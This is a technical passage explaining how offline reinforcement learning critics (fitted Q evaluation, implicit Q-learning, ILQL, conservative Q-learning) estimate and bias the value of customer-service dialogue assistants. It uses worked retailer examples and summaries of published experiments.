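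Paine and colleagues compared policies and found that the size of the overestimates depended greatly on how a policy was trained. Some policies imitated the logged actions, others imitated mainly the logged actions with high estimated values, and those trained with D4PG could choose any action to which their critic assigned a high value. The critics from training overestimated values on every task, most of all for D4PG. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG had the highest estimated values but actually performed worst. Refitting a critic with fitted Q evaluation greatly reduced the overestimates, but those for D4PG on the humanoid tasks remained large.

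Paine and colleagues used the same data for training and evaluation, so shared errors are a plausible cause of the remaining overestimates. D4PG policies also move further from the logged actions, which would make evaluation harder even with separate data. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

Choosing among finished assistants creates a milder form of the same bias. If ten assistants are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest estimate will be about 4.6 points too high on average. The retailer can avoid this by choosing an assistant on one half of its logs and estimating that assistant's value on the other half, provided the engineers used neither half for training. If the retailer has only one candidate, and the engineers built it without using the logs or a critic trained on them, this bias does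 not arise, but extrapolation error remains.

### What counts as unseen in text

Checking whether the logs contain evidence about how customers would respond to a reply is more useful than searching for its exact wording. Almost every sentence a language model writes is new, so an exact search would classify nearly all of the new assistant's replies as unseen.

The logged outcomes of a reply are often reasonable evidence about a paraphrase of it. Customers will probably respond in much the same way to "Could you send me your order number?" and "What's the order number, please?", and a language model is likely to represent the two requests similarly. This inference fails when a small change in wording changes the meaning, as with "You will get a refund" and "You may get a refund".

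A new strategy is much harder to evaluate. If the new assistant offers store credit and the old one offered only refunds, the logs contain no data on how many customers would accept store credit. The two offers share most of their words, so the critic may give store credit a value close to that of a refund. More logs from the old assistant would make the estimated value of refunds more precise without adding evidence about store credit.

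Even a reply that is common in the data can be unseen in a particular conversation. "Your refund is on its way" might appear near the end of hundreds of solved sessions. If the new assistant writes it at turn two, before checking the order, the critic may still give it a high value because of those successes. LAVA_kl's premature booking confirmation in the replay example was a similar mistake. A search for unseen replies therefore has to compare each reply together with its transcript.

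A small share of new strategies can affect many conversations. Suppose staff read a sample of the new assistant's replies and judge that 5% have no close counterpart in the logs. If these replies occur independently across turns, about 26% of six-turn conversations contain at least one. Each of those conversations could in principle succeed or fail, so the logs alone leave a range of 26 percentage points for the success rate. The critic's single estimate depends on the assumption that similar text leads to similar outcomes.

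### Early remedies in dialogue

Researchers who trained dialogue policies offline met these problems early, and they first tried to fix them by keeping the policy close to ordinary language. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) trained chatbots on about 45,000 logged pairs of user messages and replies. Each action was one token from a vocabulary of 20,000, and the rewards came from signs such as laughter or positive sentiment in the user's response. With ordinary Q-learning, the bot wrote sentences such as "where did you say to me?", which resembled nothing in the data.

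Their method penalises the policy for departing from a pre-trained language model. For each token, it adds

$$\log p(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

to the scaled reward, where $p$ is the pre-trained model's probability and $\pi$ is the policy's. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the pre-trained model gives it 0.001, the added term is about −6.2. On average this term is the negative of the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

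To counter overestimation, Jaques and colleagues also computed each next-state value several times, with different parts of the network switched off at random, and used the lowest result. This lowers the estimate where the results disagree, but the estimate can still be too high because all the results can share the same error.

Eighty crowd workers talked to the resulting bots and rated them on five seven-point scales, including quality and fluency. Ordinary Q-learning scored 8.70 in total. A version of Fujimoto and colleagues' batch-constrained method, which chooses only actions that are likely under a model of the data, scored 10.17, and Q-learning with the KL penalty scored 12.18. The pre-trained model without any reinforcement learning scored 16.03, with its largest advantage in diversity. The KL penalty made offline training less harmful, but people still rated the original model higher.

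In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) estimate Q-values for whole replies. They argue that a Q-function trained only on logged responses is unlikely to be accurate for arbitrary strings, so a maximum over all strings would select those whose values it overestimates. Their main method, CHAI-prop, fine-tunes GPT-2 on the logged conversations and uses it to generate five candidate replies at each next state. The Bellman target takes the maximum over only these candidates. The critic is a small network whose inputs are averaged GPT-2 embeddings, the price and the type of action.

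The task was bargaining over second-hand goods. The data came from crowd workers who had played buyer and seller for 6,682 Craigslist advertisements. CHAI played the seller and could send a message, make an offer, accept or reject. For a sale, it earned ten times the ratio of the sale price to the list price, and for a rejected deal it lost 20 points. In use, CHAI combined five proposed replies with five proposed prices, scored all 25 combinations, and sampled one, favouring high scores. Always sending the highest-scoring one had made its replies too uniform.

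Verma and colleagues tested each seller in 200 negotiations against each of five simulated buyers. The earlier system in this table chose a dialogue act and then retrieved a sentence to express it, and its training rewarded long conversations. Revenue is a fraction of the list price, and failed deals count as zero.

| Seller | Deals accepted | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI-prop | 81.9% | 0.65 |
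| Earlier retrieval system | 80.4% | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 alone | 32.9% | 0.21 |

CHAI-prop closed far more deals than the language model that generated its proposals, so the critic's ranking helped. It did no better than the strongest retrieval system, though it needed no hand-designed dialogue acts. Its acceptance rate varied from 57.5% against the toughest simulated buyer to 99% against two of the others. In a study with 16 people, CHAI-prop scored 15.84 out of 20 for fluency, coherence, relevance and human-likeness, compared with 12.84 for GPT-2 alone.

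These results come from actual negotiations, with simulated buyers or people, and do not show whether the critic's values predicted revenue. Maximisation bias would still affect those values. With five equally good proposals and errors of up to 0.10, the highest estimate is about 0.067 too high at each turn. A variant with a conservative penalty addressed overestimation more directly.

### Why a fixed policy cannot take the same constraint

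In training, engineers can restrict the policy to replies that the critic can score reliably. But in evaluation the target policy is fixed, so replacing its replies in the Bellman target with ones the critic can score more reliably gives an estimate for a different policy.

In the ten-session example, a proposal model trained on the logs would offer C at $s_2$ and never E. The estimate would return to 0.625 regardless of how customers would respond to E, although the true value could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75. The restricted estimate is more stable only because it leaves out the reply whose value is uncertain. A KL penalty in the reward causes a different problem, because the estimate then becomes a success rate minus a penalty for unusual wording.

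An exception is an assistant that samples $N$ drafts from the old assistant that produced the logs and sends the one with the highest critic score. Its probability of sending a given reply is at most $N$ times the old assistant's, so it never sends a reply the old assistant could not have produced. Coverage of whole conversations can still be poor because this bound multiplies across turns. With eight drafts, the bound on the probability ratio is 8 for one turn but $8^6=262{,}144$ for six.

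Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) study this design in simulated navigation, manipulation and puzzle tasks in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They train one model to imitate the logged actions, freeze it, and train a critic separately. When the agent acts, the imitation model proposes several actions and the critic picks one. Across 30 tasks, the average success rate was 68.49%, compared with 47.89% for a policy that learned from the same type of critic during training.

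The critic's choices accounted for most of the gain. On a task with two cubes, a single proposal succeeded about 5% of the time and a random choice from 32 about 7%, but the critic's choice from four succeeded 77% of the time. With 32 proposals, the critic's success rate fell to 62%. Lin and colleagues attribute such declines to unusual actions that appear among more proposals and that the critic overvalues. They also note that the critic cannot choose a good action that the imitation model never proposes, which is a serious limit if the retailer wants a strategy that the old assistant lacked.

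These results concern the critic's ranking of actions, not the accuracy of its values. To estimate the success rate of a reranking assistant, the retailer should treat the critic that picks the drafts as a fixed part of the target policy. At each next state in a separate set of logs, the old assistant writes eight drafts and the fixed critic picks one. A second critic, trained only on those logs, then scores the chosen draft, and that score is used in the Bellman target.

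## Implicit Q-learning critics and the value they estimate

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains a critic by scoring only logged replies, which keeps the extrapolation errors of fitted Q evaluation out of the Bellman targets. It also needs no sampled replies, so a language-model critic takes much less computation to train. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) presents the method as a way to find better policies. IQL does not estimate the value of a given target policy, because training does not use that policy.

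### Two regressions on logged replies

Kostrikov and colleagues start from SARSA, which they describe as fitted Q evaluation of the policy that produced the data. Like SARSA, IQL uses only logged replies, but it gives more weight to the better ones. It alternates between two updates:

1. For each logged transcript and reply, compute the Q-value with a slowly updated copy of the Q-network, and move the state value $V_\psi(s)$ towards it, using an asymmetric squared error:

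$$L_V=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)\right|u^2\,\right],\qquad u=Q_{\bar\theta}(s,a)-V_\psi(s)$$

2. For each logged transition, move $Q_\theta(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma V_\psi(s')$, using the ordinary squared error.

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if the reply's Q-value is below $V_\psi(s)$ and 0 otherwise. Errors therefore have a weight of $\tau$ for replies above $V_\psi(s)$ and $1-\tau$ for replies below it. With $\tau=0.9$, errors on replies above $V_\psi(s)$ count nine times as much as errors on those below, which pulls the state value towards the better replies. The resulting state value is an *expectile*, an asymmetric average.

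The first update scores only replies from the log. The target in the second update requires the transcript $s'$ but no reply to it. In a separate step that does not affect the critic, Kostrikov and colleagues train a policy to imitate the logged replies, giving each reply a weight that grows exponentially with its Q-value minus $V$.

### What the expectile does to a success rate

If a share $p$ of the logged replies in some state have a Q-value of 1 and the rest have a Q-value of 0, the expectile is the number $m$ that minimises

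$$\tau p\,(1-m)^2+(1-\tau)(1-p)\,m^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\tau p(1-m)=(1-\tau)(1-p)m$, and therefore

$$m=\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+(1-\tau)(1-p)}$$

This multiplies the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, by $\tau/(1-\tau)$.

| $\tau$ | Expectile for $p=0.1$ | Expectile for $p=0.5$ | Expectile for $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.900 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.955 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.988 |
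| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

At $\tau=0.5$ the expectile is the mean, and IQL becomes SARSA. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that the state value never falls as $\tau$ rises, and that it approaches the value of the best logged action as $\tau$ approaches 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls $\tau$ the degree of optimism within the data and says that 0.7 balances exploiting the best observed actions with allowing for noise in finite samples. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for simulated walking and running, and 0.9 for mazes where the agent had to combine parts of different routes.

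### Whose value the critic estimates

The critic's values belong to a modified version of the old assistant. Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023), in *IDQL*, prove that IQL's state value is the average Q-value under an implicit policy,

$$\pi_{\text{imp}}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_b(a\mid s)\,\left|\tau-\mathbb{1}\left(Q(s,a)<V(s)\right)\right|$$

This policy multiplies the behaviour policy's probability by $\tau$ for replies above the state value and by $1-\tau$ for replies below it, then rescales.

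In the ten-session example, the old assistant gave replies C and D equally often at $s_1$, with success rates of 0.75 and 0.25. With $\tau=0.9$, the implicit policy gives C 90% of the time, so $V(s_1)=0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.25=0.70$. At $s_2$ the only logged reply is C, so $V(s_2)=0.50$. The critic therefore values opening A at 0.70 and opening B at 0.50, and averaging over a target policy that opens with each equally often gives 0.60. The average stays at 0.60 whatever the target policy does next:

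| Target policy's reply after opening A | Fitted Q evaluation | IQL, $\tau=0.5$ | IQL, $\tau=0.9$ | IQL, $\tau$ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| C or D equally often | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| Always D | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.625 |

All three target policies give C after opening B. IQL's estimate can be too low, as in the first row with $\tau=0.9$, or too high, as in the third row. Where the estimate is right, the target policy happens to match the policy whose value IQL estimates.

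The gap widens in longer conversations. Suppose a six-turn conversation succeeds only if the assistant avoids a fatal mistake in every reply. The old assistant makes a fatal mistake in 10% of its replies, so it succeeds in $0.9^6\approx53\%$ of conversations. The new one makes a fatal mistake in 5% and succeeds in about 74%. With $\tau=0.9$, the implicit policy makes a fatal mistake in only 1.2% of its replies. Averaging the critic's Q-values over the new assistant's first reply therefore gives $0.95\times0.988^5\approx89\%$. This is the success rate if the new assistant writes the first reply and the implicit policy writes the other five. With $\tau=0.5$, the average is 56% because the old assistant writes the other five. Setting $\tau$ to about 0.68 would give the correct 74%, but the retailer could choose that value only if it already knew how often the new assistant makes fatal mistakes.

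The critic in IQL estimates the value of the implicit policy, which generally differs from the policy IQL trains because the strength of the weighting in the imitation step is set separately from $\tau$. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues sample actions from a model of the behaviour policy and can reweight them to match the implicit policy. They got better results by always taking the sample with the highest Q-value, which is a third policy with its own value.

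When IQL's critic is used to score a new assistant, it still has to extrapolate the Q-value of any opening reply that is not in the logs, just as in fitted Q evaluation. New replies later in the conversation do not affect the estimate. In the earlier example with reply E, IQL gives opening B a value of 0.50 whether or not the target policy gives E next, although B's true value could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

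### Lucky customers

A reply can look good because of the customer who received it. Kostrikov and colleagues first considered a simpler design, with one network that takes the expectile of the Bellman targets directly. They rejected it because a high target might reflect a lucky transition instead of a good action. Suppose customers in the same situation all receive the same reply, and it leads to success for 10% of them. With $\tau=0.9$, this design would value the reply at 0.50.

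Using two networks solves this in principle. The Q-network averages over what users do next, so the expectile applies only to differences between replies. *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) notes that the second network is unnecessary in deterministic environments, where an action always has the same consequence. Dialogue needs both networks because users can respond to the same reply in different ways.

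However, the Q-network can average over customers only if several of them received the same reply, or replies that it treats as similar. Take 1,000 sessions that open with the same customer message and have a success rate of 62%. The old assistant worded its reply differently each time, but all the wordings were equally good, so the correct state value is 0.62 for any $\tau$. The value at $\tau=0.9$ depends on how far the Q-network has memorised the outcomes:

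| What the Q-network learns | Q after a success | Q after a failure | $V$ at $\tau=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average for all wordings | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Halfway between | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Each session's own outcome | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |

The expectile can reflect luck as well as the quality of a reply. Later in a conversation, every transcript is unique, so each state has only one logged reply. With full memorisation, the expectile at each state is then just the value of that reply, and IQL gives the same values as Monte Carlo regression. The inflation from luck is greatest where the V-network groups similar transcripts but the Q-network still memorises individual sessions.

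Kostrikov and colleagues train two Q-networks and use the lower of their predictions, but this does little to prevent overestimation because both networks learn from the same customer response. The retailer could instead train the Q-network on half of its conversations and fit the V-network to the Q-network's predictions on the other half. A reply's own outcome would then no longer affect its score, although the Q-network's remaining errors would still raise the expectile.

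### Implicit language Q-learning

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) adapted IQL to text in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, treating each token as an action. Their method, ILQL, uses three copies of GPT-2 small. The first learns to imitate the logged text. The second has two Q heads that each output a value for every possible next token, and one V head. The third is a slowly updated copy of the second, and the lower of its two Q-values is used for the expectile. ILQL also adds a small conservative term to the loss, which lowers the values of tokens the logs do not support.

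ILQL does not train a separate policy. It adjusts the imitation model's token probabilities while generating text:

$$\pi(a\mid h)\propto\pi_b(a\mid h)\,e^{\beta\left(Q(h,a)-V(h)\right)}$$

Here $h$ is the text so far and $\beta$ sets the critic's influence. If two tokens are equally likely under the imitation model and have advantages of 0.1 and −0.1, setting $\beta=8$ raises the first token's probability from 50% to 83%.

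If every Q-value in a state is off by the same amount, the error cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so the assistant's performance can't be used to check whether the values are too high or too low overall.

Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on Visual Dialogue, a dataset in which one speaker asks questions about an image that only the other can see. The agent asked the questions, and a simulated partner answered. The agent lost one point for every turn at which a separate model could not yet identify the image well enough from the conversation. In the yes/no version of the task, it also lost two points whenever its partner answered just "yes" or "no". The logs contain many yes/no questions, so an agent that imitates the logs scores badly.

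| Method | Score on the yes/no task |
|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.57 |
| Single-step method (ILQL with $\tau=0.5$) | −5.91 |
| Token-level conservative Q-learning | −7.32 |
| Fine-tuning on the best conversations | −7.48 |
| Fine-tuning on all conversations | −10.85 |

Most of the improvement over fine-tuning also appears with $\tau=0.5$, where the critic estimates the behaviour policy's value. A higher expectile adds a further 0.34 points, with reported margins of 0.13 for ILQL and 0.14 for the single-step method. Snell and colleagues tried twelve settings for ILQL but only three for the single-step method and reported the best-scoring one for each, so selection may account for part of the gain. Under a stricter penalty that also covered answers such as "I can't tell", the gain was larger (−6.57 against −7.63). With no penalty, the two methods scored about the same.

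All these scores come from conversations with the simulated partner, so they measure the resulting policy, not the accuracy of the critic's values. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues derived policies from their best ILQL critic in two other ways. A policy trained by weighted imitation, as in the original IQL, scored −5.96, and one trained with a method called GOLD scored −7.58. Because the three policies from this critic scored differently, its values cannot have been equally accurate for all of them. The critic also used a discount factor of 0.99 per token, which shrank later penalties in its values.

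For Wordle, a game of guessing a hidden word in six tries, the researchers examined only how the Q-values ranked actions. They built a dataset in which 9% of the games came from a strong player. Another 45.5% came from a player who made the same first two guesses and then repeated them, and the rest came from a mediocre player. ILQL's critic ranked the strong player's opening higher, while the single-step critic ranked the mediocre player's higher. ILQL's ranking is better for choosing a guess. But only about one in six of the logged games with the strong opening continued well, so the single-step critic's ranking correctly reflected how such games usually went under the players in the data, which makes it the better critic for evaluating the behaviour policy.

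Snell and colleagues also tested ILQL with noisy rewards. They trained agents to write Reddit comments, scoring harmless comments 0, moderately toxic ones −5 and toxic ones −10, and then randomly replaced the middle score with one of the extremes. ILQL still scored 0, while the score for fine-tuning on only the best comments fell from −0.74 to −1.61. The critic had evidently averaged out enough noise to avoid toxic comments. But the single-step method also scored 0, and the expectile was only 0.6, so the test does not show whether a high expectile inflates the values when rewards are noisy.

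### Later critics for choosing replies

Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, used ILQL to rank candidate replies. One of their datasets, ABCD, contains over 10,000 retail customer-service conversations. A base model wrote several replies to each logged context, and the critic picked one. A reply counted as a success if an automatic measure scored it as close enough in meaning to the human agent's reply. On ABCD, ILQL's choices succeeded 28.5% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the base model's own ranking.

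Each episode in this study was a single reply, with no customer response. The critic estimated whether the finished reply would resemble the human agent's, not whether the customer's problem would be solved. Sodhi and colleagues also suggest that dialogue generation forms a tree, in which different sequences of text never return to a shared state. This would limit a major benefit of IQL, its ability to join the good start of one logged sequence to the good end of another. For whole transcripts, the critic can make such connections only by treating different conversations as similar.

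More recent work also uses these critics to decide what an agent should do. *DiPS* (2026) uses IQL to choose among policies at each turn of conversations meant to persuade people to evacuate in an emergency. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) attaches Q and V heads to a language model's last-token representation, so the critic scores whole replies instead of tokens. *Grounded in Reality* (2025), which also learns from offline dialogue logs, avoids long-horizon value functions because the possible histories and replies are effectively infinite and the estimates would be unstable.

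Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, tried to supply the missing outcomes. A language model read each completed conversation and proposed better replies at earlier points. A second model, fine-tuned on the logs, then wrote the rest of the conversation, including the other person's responses. The researchers trained Q- and V-functions on the original and rewritten conversations together and generated text as ILQL does. Without fine-tuning, many language models wrote overly agreeable responses, which made the new conversations too positive. Even a critic that fitted such conversations perfectly would overestimate success with real customers.

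Gupta, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Expert Dialogue Management*, used IQL to choose among candidate replies from a language model. The reward was the sentiment of the user's next message, and the critic took a compressed representation of the conversation as input. In five-turn conversations with a simulated user, their best IQL system averaged a return of 4.25 after training on Reddit conversations and 1.47 after training on film dialogue. A simpler system that considered only the next message averaged 4.30 and 1.30, respectively. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the standard offline methods may not have helped with planning. A critic that doesn't estimate the value of later turns can therefore match IQL at choosing replies, so a high return is weak evidence that IQL's long-term values are accurate.

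The SAIQL variant takes the expectile over new replies written by ten specialised models, or *experts*, instead of over the logged replies. It scored higher with the simulated user, at 4.65 and 2.61. But when 80 people rated the systems trained on Reddit conversations, SAIQL scored lower than ordinary IQL for improving sentiment (0.57 against 0.72), with wide margins of error on both scores.

SAIQL would become fitted Q evaluation if the target policy generated the new replies and $\tau$ were 0.5. The V-network would then learn the target policy's average Q-value, as in the ArCHer losses described earlier. A retailer with working IQL code could make both changes easily, but the critic would again have to score replies that no customer had answered.

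## Conservative penalties: lower bounds, calibration and rankings

Unlike implicit Q-learning, which keeps unlogged replies out of the Bellman targets, conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves them in but lowers their values. The critic's errors then tend to make the estimate too low instead of too high. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues developed CQL in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), mainly to train better policies from data that tend to make a critic overestimate. Its first step, which they also present as a way to evaluate a fixed policy, is fitted Q evaluation with an extra term in the loss. Under certain conditions, this step gives a lower bound on the policy value.

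### The penalty in one regression step

The extra term lowers the critic's average value under a chosen distribution of replies, $\mu(a\mid s)$, and raises its average value under the behaviour policy. With $y$ as the Bellman target and $\alpha$ as the strength of the penalty, the loss in one state is

$$L=\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}[Q(s,a)]\right)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

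If the critic is a table, the regression can choose each value separately. The derivative with respect to $Q(s,a)$ is $\alpha(\mu-\pi_b)+\pi_b(Q-y)$, and setting it to zero gives

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

A reply that is twice as likely under $\mu$ as in the logs loses $\alpha$, and a logged reply that $\mu$ never gives gains $\alpha$. These changes cancel when averaged over the old assistant's replies, so the penalty leaves the old assistant's own value unchanged. If $\mu$ is the target policy, the average over the target policy's replies falls by

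$$\alpha\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\right)=\alpha\sum_a\frac{\left(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\right)^2}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}$$

The sum on the right is the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence between the two policies, as *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. It is zero only when the policies are identical.

In the ten-session example, the target policy opened with A or B equally often and then always gave reply C. With $\alpha=0.1$, the penalty changes the critic's values as follows:

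| State and reply | $\pi/\pi_b$ | Value without penalty | Value with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$, C | 2 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| $s_1$, D | 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| $s_2$, C | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $s_0$, A | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| $s_0$, B | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The estimate for the target policy falls from 0.625 to 0.52. The penalty at the opening turn accounts for 0.056 of this reduction. The penalty at the second turn adds 0.05, because the Bellman target carries later penalties back to the start. In a six-turn conversation with a divergence of 1 at every turn, the total reduction would be $6\alpha$.

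The factor of one half in the loss matters when engineers copy a value of $\alpha$ from another implementation. Without that factor, the same $\alpha$ lowers the estimate by half as much.

### The lower-bound theorems and their conditions

Kumar and colleagues prove two bounds for a fixed target policy. The first applies when the penalty omits the term that raises the values of logged replies, so each value falls by $\alpha\mu/\pi_b$. If $\mu$ gives only replies that appear in the logs and $\alpha$ is large enough, with high probability every Q-value in every logged state is no higher than its true value.

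The second bound uses both terms and requires $\mu$ to be the target policy. It bounds the policy's average value in each logged state, but not the values of individual replies. In the table, for example, the penalty raises reply D's estimated value above its logged success rate. In return, the estimate is less pessimistic by exactly $\alpha$ per turn.

With unlimited data, any positive $\alpha$ is enough for either bound. With finite logs, the penalty also has to outweigh chance errors in the observed outcomes. For the second bound, this requires

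$$\alpha>\frac{C\,R}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}\;\chi^2(s)}$$

Here $n(s)$ is the number of times state $s$ appears in the logs, $\chi^2(s)$ is the divergence in that state, $R$ is the largest possible reward, and $C$ depends on the noise in the data and the confidence required. Quadrupling the logs halves the $\alpha$ needed. When $\gamma=1$ the required $\alpha$ is infinite, but a version for conversations of limited length would replace $R/(1-\gamma)$ with the largest total reward, which is 1 for the retailer.

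Because the divergence is in the denominator, the required $\alpha$ becomes very large when the new assistant behaves almost exactly like the old one. The penalty almost vanishes, but the chance error remains. If the two assistants are identical, $\alpha$ has no effect and the estimate is the logged success rate, which is too high about half the time.

The theorems also assume that every possible reply has a nonzero frequency in every logged state, which is never true of text. In the earlier example, the old assistant never gave reply E at $s_2$, so the squared error contains no target for E, while lowering E's value always reduces the penalty. In a tabular critic, that value would go to minus infinity. If the critic's outputs must lie between 0 and 1, even a tiny $\alpha$ sends it to 0. The estimate for the policy that gives C or E equally often at $s_2$ is then about 0.50, the bottom of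 the range of 0.50 to 0.75 that the logs allow. This is a valid minimum, but it comes from assuming that E always fails.

The penalty can stay finite if the critic generalises. Kumar and colleagues extend their result to linear critics, for which the bound applies to the average over logged states rather than to each state. In the earlier example with clarifying questions, the two assistants' mean numbers of questions differ by 1.5, and the number of questions has variance 0.25 in the logs. For a linear critic with a constant and this one feature, the penalty lowers the estimate by $\alpha\times1.5^2/0.25=9\alpha$ per turn, even though no logged reply contains two questions.

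However, $\alpha$ must now also offset any overestimate that arises because the critic cannot represent the Bellman targets. The retailer can't calculate how large $\alpha$ must be to do this, because the calculation requires the exact targets, which are unknown. Kumar and colleagues also give a result for neural networks, but it assumes a single gradient step per round and approximates the network as linear in its parameters. They leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

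### How a valid bound reverses a ranking

The penalty depends on how far a policy departs from the logs, so it can put a better policy behind a worse one. Suppose that the old assistant gives a common reply, $c$, 90% of the time and a rare reply, $r$, 10% of the time, and that the conversation then ends. The success rates are 0.5 for $c$ and 0.8 for $r$, and the logs are large enough to show both exactly. With the target policy as $\mu$, four policies receive these scores:

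| Policy | True value | $\chi^2$ | Score, $\alpha=0.01$ | Score, $\alpha=0.05$ | Score, $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $r$ | 0.80 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| $c$ or $r$ equally often | 0.65 | 1.78 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Old assistant | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Always $c$ | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The policy that gives each reply half the time is 12 points better than the old assistant. It stays ahead at $\alpha=0.05$, but at $\alpha=0.1$ it ranks below both the old assistant and the policy that always gives $c$. It falls behind the old assistant at about $\alpha=0.068$, where the penalty equals the 12-point advantage. Always giving $r$ is the best of the four policies, but it already ranks last at $\alpha=0.05$.

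No score in the table is above the true value, so the lower bound holds. The rankings contain errors because the bounds are loose by different amounts. More logs would not help unless the engineers also reduced $\alpha$.

The penalty also grows faster than the statistical uncertainty. With 1,000 logged sessions, of which 100 contain $r$, a one-sided 95% confidence bound would subtract about 0.036 from the estimate for the 50–50 policy and 0.066 from the estimate for always giving $r$. A penalty with $\alpha=0.02$ also subtracts 0.036 from the first estimate, but 0.18 from the second. An $\alpha$ that suits one candidate assistant can therefore be far too severe for another.

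Measurements on simulated robots are consistent with uneven underestimation. Kumar and colleagues compared the value each method predicted for its own trained policy with the return the policy earned. On three datasets for a hopping robot, CQL's predictions were too low by 43.20, 10.93 and 7.48. The largest underestimate was for the best-performing of the three policies, which was trained on the first dataset. Without the raising term, the predictions were too low by 151.36, 22.87 and 156.70. Since the gap varies this much between datasets, the retailer could not correct a conservative score by adding a fixed amount.

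Excess pessimism can hurt training too. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* mixed expert data with random actions for two simulated robots and found that CQL performed worse as the random share grew. As good actions become rarer in the data, a policy that favours them departs further from the data and receives a larger penalty. But there are also fewer expert examples to learn from, so the decline is not due to the penalty alone.

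### The common form penalises a different distribution

Most implementations of CQL replace the average under $\mu$ with a *log-sum-exp*, a smooth approximation of the maximum:

$$\alpha\left(\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

The log-sum-exp penalty has the same derivative with respect to $Q(s,a)$ as a penalty with $\mu(a\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)}$. This distribution depends on the critic's scores, not the target policy. That suits policy learning, where the danger is that the policy will favor actions with high scores. Levine and colleagues explain that choosing $\mu$ to maximize the penalty pushes down high Q-values.

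For a fixed target policy, this form does not always give a lower bound. In the example with $c$ and $r$, the fitted values at $\alpha=0.1$ are 0.54 for $c$ and 0.43 for $r$, so the policy that always gives $c$ scores 0.54, above its true value of 0.50. The old assistant scores 0.53, the 50–50 policy 0.48 and the policy that always gives $r$ 0.43. These scores rank the four policies in the reverse of their true order.

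Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound for this form, but only for a policy that stays close to the distribution $e^{Q}$ as training proceeds. A policy in training can meet this condition if it changes slowly. The retailer's new assistant was finished before anyone fitted the critic, so nothing keeps it close to that distribution. An engineer who turns on the conservative option in an existing library should therefore check which distribution it penalises before calling the result a bound.

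### Penalising tokens

When each action is a token, a language-model critic can compute the log-sum-exp exactly, because it scores the whole vocabulary in one pass. For a logged token $a$, the penalty is

$$\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}-Q(s,a)=-\log\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

This penalty is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for training language models, with Q-values in place of the usual token scores. Snell and colleagues use it as the conservative term in ILQL, where it adds almost no computation. They introduced it because their imitation model gave small but nonzero probabilities to extremely unlikely tokens, whose Q-values could be badly wrong. Removing the least likely tokens before sampling often worked just as well, but the penalty needed less tuning at generation time.

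The cross-entropy term also makes values reflect how common a token is. On its own, it is smallest when the probabilities computed from $e^{Q}$ match the behaviour policy. For two tokens with logged frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, this requires a difference in Q of $\log 9\approx2.2$, although two success rates can never differ by more than 1. Combined with the Bellman regression, which pulls values towards success rates, the penalty produces a compromise between success rates and log-frequencies. The fitted values may work well for generating fluent text, but they are not success rates.

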